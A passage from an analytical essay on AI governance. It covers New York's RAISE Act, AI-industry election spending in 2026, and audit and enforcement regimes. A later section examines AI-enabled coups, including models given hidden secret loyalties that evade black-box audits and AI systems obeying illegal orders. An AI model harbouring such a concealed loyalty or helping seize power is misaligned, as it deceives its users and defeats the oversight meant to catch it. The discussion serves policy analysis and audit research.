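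The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, which could cover Grok's replies on X. Regulators have acted against X and Grok, but not over political slant. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the act over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising database and barriers to researchers who wanted its data. Outside testing depends on access to such data. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened one into X, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people.

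In Britain, Ofcom requires broadcasters to treat political controversies with due impartiality, but no such duty applies to chatbots. The Online Safety Act deals mainly with illegal content and harm to children, so it does not cover a lawful but one-sided answer to an adult. The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering such answers, because it classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. But the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and xAI could argue that a general-purpose chatbot is not intended to influence votes.

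A duty to disclose would be safer than a duty to be impartial, because no official would have to decide which political answers are correct. A law could require companies to publish every standing instruction, record who changed it, and give independent researchers access for testing. Such a record would have shown who changed Grok's instructions at 3:15 one morning in May 2025, which xAI has never made public.

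## New York's RAISE Act and industry money in the 2026 elections

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a weaker one before signing it that December. A political committee funded by AI investors and executives spent more than $8 million to keep the bill's sponsor, the state legislator Alex Bores, out of Congress. Bores lost his primary, but the law survived. In November 2026, lawmakers who had written two other state AI laws won seats in the House of Representatives.

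### What the law requires

The law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to do that many, so the threshold excludes nearly every company that only uses AI.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes two levels of requirements. Anyone who trains a model covered by the act must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions before deploying it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish, and follow, a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened.

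The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. This definition would not cover a chatbot that favours its owner's politics, or a government that uses a model to search its citizens' records. So although the law gives the public some information about the most powerful AI companies, it does little about most of the ways they or their customers could gain power over others.

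### What changed before the law took effect

Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that spend heavily on computing power | Those with over $500 million in revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or huge losses | No such ban |
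| Who receives incident reports | The attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The final penalties are those Hochul's office announced when she signed the bill. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation and doesn't mention a higher cap for repeat violations. Either amount is trivial for a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic.

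Losing the ban on dangerous releases matters more. Under the first version, New York could have sued a company for releasing a model that was too dangerous, whatever the company's own policy said. Under the final version, each company writes its own framework, and the state can punish it for breaking its promises or misreporting what it does. A company can therefore limit what the state can enforce by promising less in its framework.

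Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her objection was legitimate, since a developer can't easily tell in advance which risks a court will find unreasonable. But the legislature could have defined the risk more precisely instead of dropping the ban. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry.

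The final text was based on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced a tougher bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 requires much the same frameworks and reports as the RAISE Act, but it usually gives companies 15 days to report an incident.

Unlike New York's law, California's also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who assess or manage safety risks for telling the authorities that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public, or is breaking the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. These rules could matter as much as any fine, because the state will mostly see what a company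 chooses to write down, and employees know what it left out. But they cover only a minority of the staff, and an engineer on another team who noticed a problem by chance would have to rely on general employment law.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future, the super PAC that opposed Bores, started in August 2025. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Federal filings compiled in Transformer's *Leading the Future* show that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The committee wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws.

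Leading the Future entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, in November 2025, before Hochul had signed the bill. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* reports that the group's first advert accused Bores of giving "dysfunctional bureaucrats" power over AI and costing New York jobs. The advert also claimed, inaccurately, that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him. Later adverts criticised Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir, though Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's donors.

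This campaign brought in far more money on the other side:

| Spender | Backers | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First network, partly funded by Anthropic staff | For Bores | $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a crypto executive and Anthropic investor | For Bores | $3.3 million |
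| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to the AI safety movement | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg | Himself | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

The first two amounts come from federal filings up to 1 December, which Transformer compiled in *Think Big* and *Jobs and Democracy PAC*. The others come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*, published just after the vote. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a separate tracker, listed $13.2 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC in October, so some later filings probably raised the total.

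*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Amodei and several Anthropic employees gave money to the network's super PACs without that condition, including $1 million from Amodei. But most of Jobs and Democracy PAC's money came from Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. A restricted gift can also help an election campaign indirectly, because the nonprofit can spend it on research and lobbying and use other donations for elections.

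Bores lost to Lasher on 23 June, by 35% to 39% with most of the votes counted. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its adverts may not have caused it. Lasher was a protégé of Jerry Nadler, the district's retiring representative, and had been Hochul's policy director. Nadler and Hochul both endorsed him, and Bloomberg alone spent more supporting him than Leading the Future spent opposing Bores.

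Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi also rose, from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. The committee's attacks attracted national press coverage and may have helped him raise money. They may also have lost him votes, and nobody can say which effect was larger without knowing how he would have done if the industry had ignored him.

His defeat also did not give the industry an obvious ally. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the big AI companies, and he supports a national moratorium on new data centres.

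### The November results

AI groups had planned to influence the November 2026 midterms on a much larger scale. The two main networks spent a combined $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge. They then pulled back, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Lighter federal rules that override state laws | Stricter regulation |
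| Filed spending for or against federal candidates | About $37 million | About $26 million |
| Total reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

The filed total for Leading the Future comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The filed total for Public First combines the $18.5 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent with the $7.9 million that Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* reports for the network's Republican arm. The larger totals and the results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was reported while two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided and used Public First's own figure for its network's spending.

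The two sets of totals differ so much partly because the filings cover only money spent openly to elect or defeat named federal candidates. They leave out general advertising about AI, staff costs and state races. On those figures, well over half of what Public First says it spent does not appear as spending on any federal candidate, so voters cannot trace it from the filings.

Leading the Future's record of 41 winners out of 48 is weak evidence that its money changed results, because many of its candidates were running for safe seats. Suppose a committee backs 40 candidates in districts their party always wins and eight in races that could go either way. Even if its money has no effect, it can expect about 44 winners. Public First's lower success rate may mean only that it took on harder races.

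The best evidence against the power of this money is Leading the Future's failure in the South Carolina Senate race. Together with a new committee for candidates who support data centres, it spent between $4 million and $5.2 million, depending on the count, to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. But it was a strong year for Democrats nationally, and she might have lost by more without the money.

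Campaign spending probably has more effect in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party and voters often know little about them. Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, narrowly won her North Carolina primary after Public First spent $1.6 million on her. A few hundred thousand dollars of advertising could decide a contest that close, but so could an endorsement or the effect of weather on turnout.

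### What voters were told

Much of the advertising did not discuss AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns by these groups. Leading the Future backed both the Democrat Ben McAdams in Utah and the Republican Chris Gober in Texas. One campaign told Utah voters that McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another in Texas called Gober a "MAGA warrior".

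The adverts make elections a poor check on the industry. A voter who chooses Gober because he supports Trump has expressed no view on who should regulate AI, yet the industry may gain a friendly legislator. In May, the Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that favours tighter campaign finance rules, complained to the Federal Election Commission that two of Leading the Future's committees had hidden their spending by paying through shell companies. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) sets out the complaint, which remains an allegation.

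Candidates do not always do what their backers want, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, Florida's new Republican governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI regulation. McAdams now calls for federal guardrails.

Leading the Future may have wanted mainly to frighten other legislators. Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. If a state legislator sees what Bores faced and decides not to propose a bill, the industry benefits in a way that election results don't show. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that this kind of money affects what politicians do in office as well as who gets elected. It counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave before the midterms.

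But by November, legislators had as much reason to fear voters as industry money. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Brown won back a Senate seat, partly by campaigning on unease about data centres. Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, won House seats with help from Public First.

After the Bores race, OpenAI staff objected so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future. Staff had threatened to leave en masse in 2023 to protect their chief executive from the board, but they restrained Brockman without making that threat.

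The 2026 elections constrained the industry somewhat. They made open association with AI money embarrassing, and the new members may investigate the companies through hearings and subpoenas. But electing people who promise to regulate AI doesn't guarantee that a law will pass.

### Attempts to override state laws

The industry could still undo the RAISE Act in Washington, because a federal statute can override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) notes.

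An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law breaches the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, or persuade Congress to override it. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Trump urged Congress to pass an override in 2026, but Congress had not passed one by the election. The official text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) still gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date.

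Most laws need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and Democrats will control the House from January. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, cited the 60-vote requirement as a warning to anyone who wants federal regulation of AI. The requirement also makes it harder for Congress to override state laws. If Congress passes nothing, AI companies avoid new federal rules, but the laws in New York and California stay in force. To override those laws, the industry would need a coalition that includes Democrats, some of whom would probably ask for real federal requirements in return.

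The content of a federal replacement for the state laws would matter more than who wrote it. Congress could set a minimum and let states go further, as it has with the minimum wage, or it could set a maximum, which would stop New York from requiring more. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, the companies would be free of the main American laws written specifically for frontier developers.

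### The industry's case against state laws

Leading the Future says it supports regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). A good argument for this is that a developer releases the same model in every state, so one state's rule can affect users everywhere. If one state required a test that another considered unsafe, or each state demanded its own audit, satisfying regulators would take time that a company could spend making its models safer. Small firms would find compliance harder than large ones.

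New York's law is a weak example of that problem, since the legislature rewrote it to match California's. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so small firms are exempt from them. The two laws still differ in some ways, such as the deadline for reporting incidents, but a company can comply with both by meeting the stricter deadline. The argument would be stronger if a dozen states set up separate audits with different standards.

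The companies' second argument is that regulation slows progress, and their third is that a slower America would lose to China. In its first advert for Gober, Leading the Future said American investment in technology would help to "defeat China". Losing a technological lead to an authoritarian government would do serious harm, particularly if that government used better AI to control its own people and sell surveillance abroad.

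But it is hard to see how publishing a safety framework would make the United States lose its lead. A company that spends billions of dollars on computing power can afford to write reports, and ought to know how it handles catastrophic risks anyway. China also imposes rules on language models, including compulsory tests for political content. The argument is stronger against a rule that could delay a release, like the ban New York dropped. Even then, lawmakers would have to weigh the harm from a delay against the harm from releasing a dangerous model.

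### Who can inspect and who can punish

The RAISE Act leaves New York dependent on what companies report about themselves. Three other arrangements try to get around this, and Bovens's four questions help to compare them:

| | Illinois's SB 315 | European Commission | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer? | Developers covered by the law | Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU | Six companies that signed |
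| To whom? | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The Commission's AI Office | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board |
| With what information? | The records the auditor examines | Documents it demands, and the model itself | What the company agrees to show |
| Under what sanction? | A critical audit, which the state would have to act on | Fines, or removal of the model from the EU market | None in law |

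Illinois adds an outside audit, which New York lacks. An auditor can compare a company's published promises with its test results and internal records, and may find that staff skipped a test or ignored a bad result. The audit's usefulness will depend on whether the auditor can choose which records to see and can afford to lose the company as a client. Financial auditors have missed large frauds despite decades of detailed standards, and AI safety auditing has no comparable history. Auditors cannot fine anyone, so a bad report will have an effect only if a state official, a board or the press acts on it.

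The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which require technical documentation and, for the most capable models, risk assessments and incident reports. The Commission can demand information, and if that isn't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

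The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times New York's maximum for a single violation. The company can appeal to the EU's courts. But these powers are only a few months old, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line. The Commission also needs enough skilled staff to understand what it finds, and it has to compete for them with the companies it regulates.

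On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for some of the same inspection but has no legal force. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. A board committee is of limited use if the chief executive can replace the board, as Zuckerberg can at Meta.

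An accord can still do some good, because companies can adopt it faster than Congress can pass a law, and reporters and employees can check companies' conduct against a public promise. The larger problem is that its overseer will answer to a president who had tried to cut Anthropic off from government work seven months earlier. Under a statute, a company can ask a judge whether it has broken a rule, but an official who enforces an informal accord through government contracts and public criticism could overlook a friendly company's failures and punish a critic for smaller ones.

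## A coup that needs few human supporters

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI does work that once needed human accomplices. Nobody is known to have attempted one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, is the fullest account of how it could happen, and argues that a small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy this way. Unlike with Robodebt or DOGE, there are no court rulings or contracts to check this against, but there is already evidence on several of the premises.

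Forethought assumes AI that beats the best human experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. It also assumes that AI can control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. It estimates that an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system by 2030, if each copy ran as efficiently as a human brain.

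The scenario has three risk factors, and Forethought says they all depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of 2025. That is true of the most dramatic versions, but each has a weaker version that could work with less:

| Risk factor | Needs AI better than top experts | Could work with less |
|---|---|---|
| AI staff loyal to one leader | Robots that replace most of an army | Software that replaces censors, clerks and analysts |
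| Secret loyalties | A loyalty hidden in military systems that the best auditors cannot find | A chatbot that favours one politician when certain subjects come up |
| Exclusive access to the strongest AI | Designing and building new weapons in secret | A few months' lead in finding flaws in other people's software |

The items in the right-hand column fall short of a coup, but they could help a sitting leader weaken the courts, the opposition and the press over several years. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding.

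### What coups have required

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups have been rare in mature democracies because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

Soldiers' expectations about who will win a coup matter as much as their loyalties. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh describes a coup as a coordination problem among soldiers. Most of them badly want to avoid being on the losing side or fighting their own comrades, so each tries to guess what the others will do and backs whoever seems likely to win. Plotters therefore try to make their victory look certain before it is, often by seizing a broadcasting station in the first hours and announcing that they are already in charge.

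A few battalions have sometimes been enough to take over a country, because the plotters needed a small number of people to act and a much larger number to stay in their barracks.

AI could reduce the number of people who have to take part in a coup. Suppose each person independently has a 95% chance of complying. The chance that all n people comply is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.6% for 100 people and 77% for five. On these figures, a plotter who replaced 95 of 100 accomplices with machines would be much more likely to succeed.

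But if Singh is right, people in a coup do not decide independently. Suppose instead that nine times out of ten the coup looks like succeeding, and each person then complies with a probability of 0.99. The tenth time it looks like failing, and the probability drops to 0.59. The average is still 0.95, but the results are very different:

| How people decide | All 100 comply | All 5 comply |
|---|---|---|
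| Independently | 0.6% | 77% |
| By whether the coup looks like succeeding | 33% | 86% |
| Everyone does the same as everyone else | 95% | 95% |

Needing fewer supporters helps a plotter less the more closely people follow one another, because they then tend to cooperate or refuse together. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Crowds gathered outside, many of the soldiers moved slowly, and legislators got in and voted the decree down within hours. Each soldier could see the crowd, the legislators and the other soldiers' hesitation, so one soldier's reluctance could encourage others to hold back.

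Plotters can also choose whom to ask and replace people who refuse. At the Social Security Administration, the Trump administration needed only one willing official at the top. So 0.6% greatly exaggerates how well large numbers of people protect a country.

Needing fewer people also helps a plotter keep the plan secret. Anyone who has to know the plan in advance can report it, and a single report may be enough to stop it. Even an officer who would never disobey an order might tell his wife about it.

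### AI staff loyal to one leader

An AI workforce could become loyal to one leader without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads a government to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some situations.

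In another scenario, which needs no robots, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch. The AI is instructed to put his directives first, and it is subject to only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts let him go ahead.

These scenarios are believable because the leaders in them have real authority. A president is supposed to direct the executive branch, and an army whose software ignored the commander-in-chief would be dangerous too. A leader can have ordinary reasons to ask for obedient AI, and later holders of the office will inherit it.

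Refusing orders is the hardest part of this to get right. Developers design today's military AI to follow instructions and leave human operators responsible for keeping its use legal. Soldiers in many countries have a duty to refuse plainly criminal orders. If a machine replaces both the soldier and the operator, someone has to decide whether it has the same duty.

To prevent coups, Forethought wants autonomous weapons to sometimes refuse an order even when an officer insists that it is legal. It expects people to be reluctant to trust software with that judgement. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that Forethought is right about this, since the appeals court treated the chance that Claude might decline a task as a security risk. The reluctance is reasonable, because a weapon that wrongly refuses to fire during an attack can get people killed.

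An automated force would also behave more uniformly than a human one. When a hundred soldiers receive the same order, they may disagree about whether to obey, and the first to refuse can encourage others to do the same. A hundred copies of one model will mostly do the same thing, as the bottom row of the table shows. The developer determines that behavior when it trains the model, so the quality of a single rule about refusing orders could decide whether a whole brigade refuses or none of it does.

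No country has an army like that. Forethought points out that a coup would not need one, since controlling a fraction of the forces might be enough if the rest did not intervene. But the humans in a half-automated army could still fight back, or refuse to fuel and repair the machines.

Government office work is much closer to being automated than infantry work, and AI already does part of the job of China's censors and of the contract reviewers at Veterans Affairs. Forethought notes that governments often lack the staff to fully use their legal powers. Suppose nearly every business in a city breaks some minor rule, but inspectors can visit only one in fifty each year. AI that read every filing could find a violation almost anywhere, and a mayor could then prosecute only the owners who fund his opponents. Each case would be legally sound, and no inspector would have to know how the mayor chose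 whom to prosecute.

A leader who works this way may never need a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes a future United States in which elections continue and people vote for whoever offers them the nicest benefits. Behind the scenes, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what the public hears. Nobody in that scenario has to order a soldier to break the law, so rules about refusing illegal orders would not help.

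### Secret loyalties and what audits find

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to instill a secret loyalty, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also do so.

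In 2025 it argued that giving a prominent model such a loyalty unnoticed would be very difficult for anyone, because the work took many skilled people. The danger would grow if AI took over AI research, because fewer employees would be able to notice and models that helped to build their successors might pass the loyalty on. This part of the scenario therefore depends on automated research, which the leading companies are working towards but have not achieved, so their human staff are still a serious obstacle.

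Researchers have begun to measure how well audits find hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a fairly harmless aim without disclosing it. The model tried to please the automated system that had scored its answers in training, even where users would not want that. Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model, and three of them found the aim. Those three could examine the model itself and its training data, while the fourth could only ask the model questions.

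That is encouraging, but the auditors were looking for something that affected many ordinary answers. A loyalty that matters only in rare situations is harder to find. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that auditors who could see only a model's answers seldom detected a planted loyalty to a politician, though they did somewhat better when they knew whom it served. Checks of the training data worked better. Their models were small, and the largest frontier models might be easier or harder to audit.

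In both studies, the auditor's level of access makes a great difference. An auditor who is only allowed to talk to the model has roughly the same access as a voter talking to Grok. Forethought recommends giving auditors the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the code that produced both, with a record of who changed that code.

Companies have some reason to resist outside audits, because each auditor would see their most valuable secrets and could leak them. One compromise is to give internal teams full access and outsiders less. But if the chief executive is the suspect, the company's own employees are poorly placed to clear him.

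The value of a clean audit report depends on how often the audit would catch a model with a secret loyalty. Suppose one model in a hundred had a secret loyalty, and the audit never wrongly flagged a model. If the audit would catch three in four of the disloyal models, finding nothing would lower the chance of a secret loyalty from 1% to about 0.25%. If it would catch only one in ten, finding nothing would lower the chance to 0.9%, and the buyer would have learned almost nothing. A defence ministry that buys AI needs to know how often its audits would catch disloyal models, but nobody yet knows this for the most advanced models.

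Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the White House Accord does not provide for a public authority to receive audit reports. If an audit found that an AI system was loyal to the chief executive, the report would go only to the company's board, whose members may owe him their seats. A law requiring the findings to go to a regulator and a legislative committee at the same time would solve much of this problem.

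### Exclusive access and close competition

If everyone had equally good AI, people resisting a coup would have systems as capable as the plotter's. But Forethought expects access to the best AI to narrow in two ways.

The number of leading developers may fall. One estimate puts the cost of the largest training run at over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, which few organisations can afford. A government might also merge the leading projects for national security. Within each company, fewer people may have access to the models. Ordinary employees can currently use versions with few safeguards, but a company may restrict access to these versions as they become more dangerous, and then exempt its chief executive. If AI replaces the researchers, only a few senior people may still have access.

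The record of competition so far counts against the first of these, exclusive access. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes ChatGPT and Claude as fairly interchangeable and puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of each other. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. RAND's *Settlement and Governance Behind the AI Frontier* says that open models and millions of AI agents are already widely distributed and largely beyond anyone's control. Such wide, uncontrolled access brings its own dangers.

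On present evidence, then, no company or government is about to have powerful AI that nobody else can match. But competition may not stay close once AI does most of the research. A three-month lead is small at today's pace. If progress ran ten times faster, the same lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace, and the leader's systems might be able to do things that its rivals could neither copy nor detect. Cotra thinks a single company could gain unprecedented power this way, even though the race is close now.

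Forethought's *AGI and World Government* says such a runaway lead depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how far one project can keep the gains to itself. Progress could slow because the leader runs short of chips or because the remaining problems get harder. Rivals could catch up by hiring the leader's staff, stealing its methods or studying what its products do. Nobody has observed AI research running without people, so there is little data for or against the possibility of such a lead.

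Open models are also a weaker safeguard than they look. A university that downloads a model may be able to run a few hundred copies, while the company that trained a rival model can run millions. Even if the two models were equally capable, the company could use its data centres to search more software for flaws or design more weapons.

A limited form of exclusive access already exists. In spring 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding software flaws for general release. It gave selected organisations, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, early access so they could repair their own systems. That was probably safer than releasing the model to everyone, but it let one company decide who could defend themselves first, with no law governing its choice. Anthropic's lead may have been short, but a few months could be enough for someone who only needed to disrupt a government's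 communications during a crisis.

### Whether AI should obey the law

The simplest remedy is to build AI that refuses to break the law, whoever gives the order. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, warns against "AI henchmen", agents that serve their employer faithfully and ignore legal limits. It proposes that developers design agents to obey a broad set of laws, especially when those agents work for the government. Human officials already have such duties, so the proposal would extend an existing check to AI. Forethought lists obedience to the law first among its recommended rules.

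The main objection is that someone has to decide what is lawful. Suppose a president postpones an election under an emergency statute. His attorney general calls this lawful, the opposition calls it a coup, and the courts have not ruled. If the software defers to the president's lawyers, it will help him. If it decides for itself, its developer will have settled a constitutional crisis through training choices. If it waits for the courts, it may be useless in a real emergency.

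Robodebt shows that the problem also arises outside emergencies. If a law-following AI system had sent out the debt notices in 2016, the department in charge would have told it that income averaging was legal. The system would have refused only if it had access to the contrary advice from 2014 and treated that advice as correct.

Still, the objection is weaker for the acts that matter most in a coup. No serious legal argument supports arresting a parliament to stop it voting. A developer could train a system to continue routine work during a dispute, but to wait for a court ruling before doing anything drastic and hard to undo, such as detaining legislators or cutting off a broadcaster. This would not prevent many other abuses, including lawful ones like the purchase of location data. It would also offer little protection where the ruler controls the courts, because the law there may require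 the software to help him.

### Rules in published specifications

Developers can also write rules about power into a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave and guides its training. These rules can cover acts that no law forbids. Forethought gives the example of planting a secret loyalty, which may not be illegal.

Anthropic's rule against helping with illegitimate power grabs is one such rule, and in extreme cases Claude must follow it regardless of instructions or arguments. In late 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec similarly ruled out using the company's models for persecution, mass surveillance or undermining people's participation in civic life.

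Anthropic acknowledges that these rules have limits. The absolute ban applies only to flagrant cases, and Claude has to use judgement in less obvious ones. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainstream models, not those it trains for specialised purposes. Someone planning a coup would be most interested in a model specialised for military use.

A company can also rewrite its own rules. Anthropic and a nonprofit asked roughly 1,000 Americans how they would change Claude's constitution. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that companies alone decide whether and how to use such input. Amodei has suggested joint oversight by several democratic governments, because he fears one government could abuse AI as easily as one company. He thinks this would take years. In the meantime, publishing the rules at least lets outsiders notice when a company weakens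 one, as reporters did when xAI edited Grok's instructions.

A rule also has to work in practice, and there is little public evidence on whether current models would refuse to help someone seize power. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi in October 2025, though the campaign apparently went ahead without it. One refusal is weak evidence of how a model would respond to a general with a plausible legal argument.

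Forethought wants companies to keep and later review records of how people use their models, instead of relying only on the models to refuse harmful requests. It argues that determined users can still bypass the safeguards on today's models, and that a model may not detect a plot because much of what a plotter would ask for looks like ordinary lobbying, legal research or security work.

Refusals also restrain customers far more than they restrain the developer. Employees can already use versions with few safeguards, and an executive who controls training could have the refusal rules removed. Rules in specifications are therefore a reasonable defence against an outside plotter or a government that buys a finished product, but a poor one against the people who run the developer.

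### Several suppliers and shared access

Armed forces could also buy AI from several independent companies, so that no single developer could turn the whole force against the state. Whether this makes a coup less likely depends on how much of the force a plotter needs. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of delivering a disloyal system, independently of the others:

| What the plotter needs | One supplier | Three suppliers |
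|---|---|---|
| The systems of every supplier | 10% | 0.1% |
| The systems of any one supplier | 10% | 27% |

If any one supplier's systems would be enough for a coup, adding suppliers raises the risk, because more companies might betray the state. This is a real concern, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough. Using several suppliers helps only if each one's share is too small to win alone and the other systems would resist. A single flaw could also affect every supplier's systems, as Cotra expects developers to train their military systems in broadly similar ways.

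Forethought also wants to divide control over the machines, so that no single person could command enough of them for a coup. Orders could pass through several officers, or need approval from more than one. This addresses the danger more directly than buying from several companies. Nuclear forces already do something similar by requiring two people to carry out a launch order. Dividing control would make the force slower, which commanders will resist most strongly in the kind of crisis that could tempt a leader to abuse his power.

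Another proposal is to share the best AI with the people who oversee the government. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, reports that Hadshar is keen for several branches of government to have access to the best systems. A legislative committee could use one to read every military contract and find any clause that puts a drone fleet under the president's personal office. Auditors could use one to check more records than any human staff could read. If a capability is too dangerous to release to the public, Forethought proposes that the company still share it with many of its own staff, its auditors, and both the executive and the legislature.

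The usual objection to giving committees access to a dangerous model is that each committee is one more place from which it could leak. A more serious objection is that better analysis doesn't give a committee any power. Democrats in Congress knew enough about DOGE to ask good questions, but they could not issue subpoenas on their own. If the president's party controls the legislature and supports him, its members may use their AI to defend him. Shared access helps a legislature that wants to act but lacks information much more than one that lacks the will or the votes.

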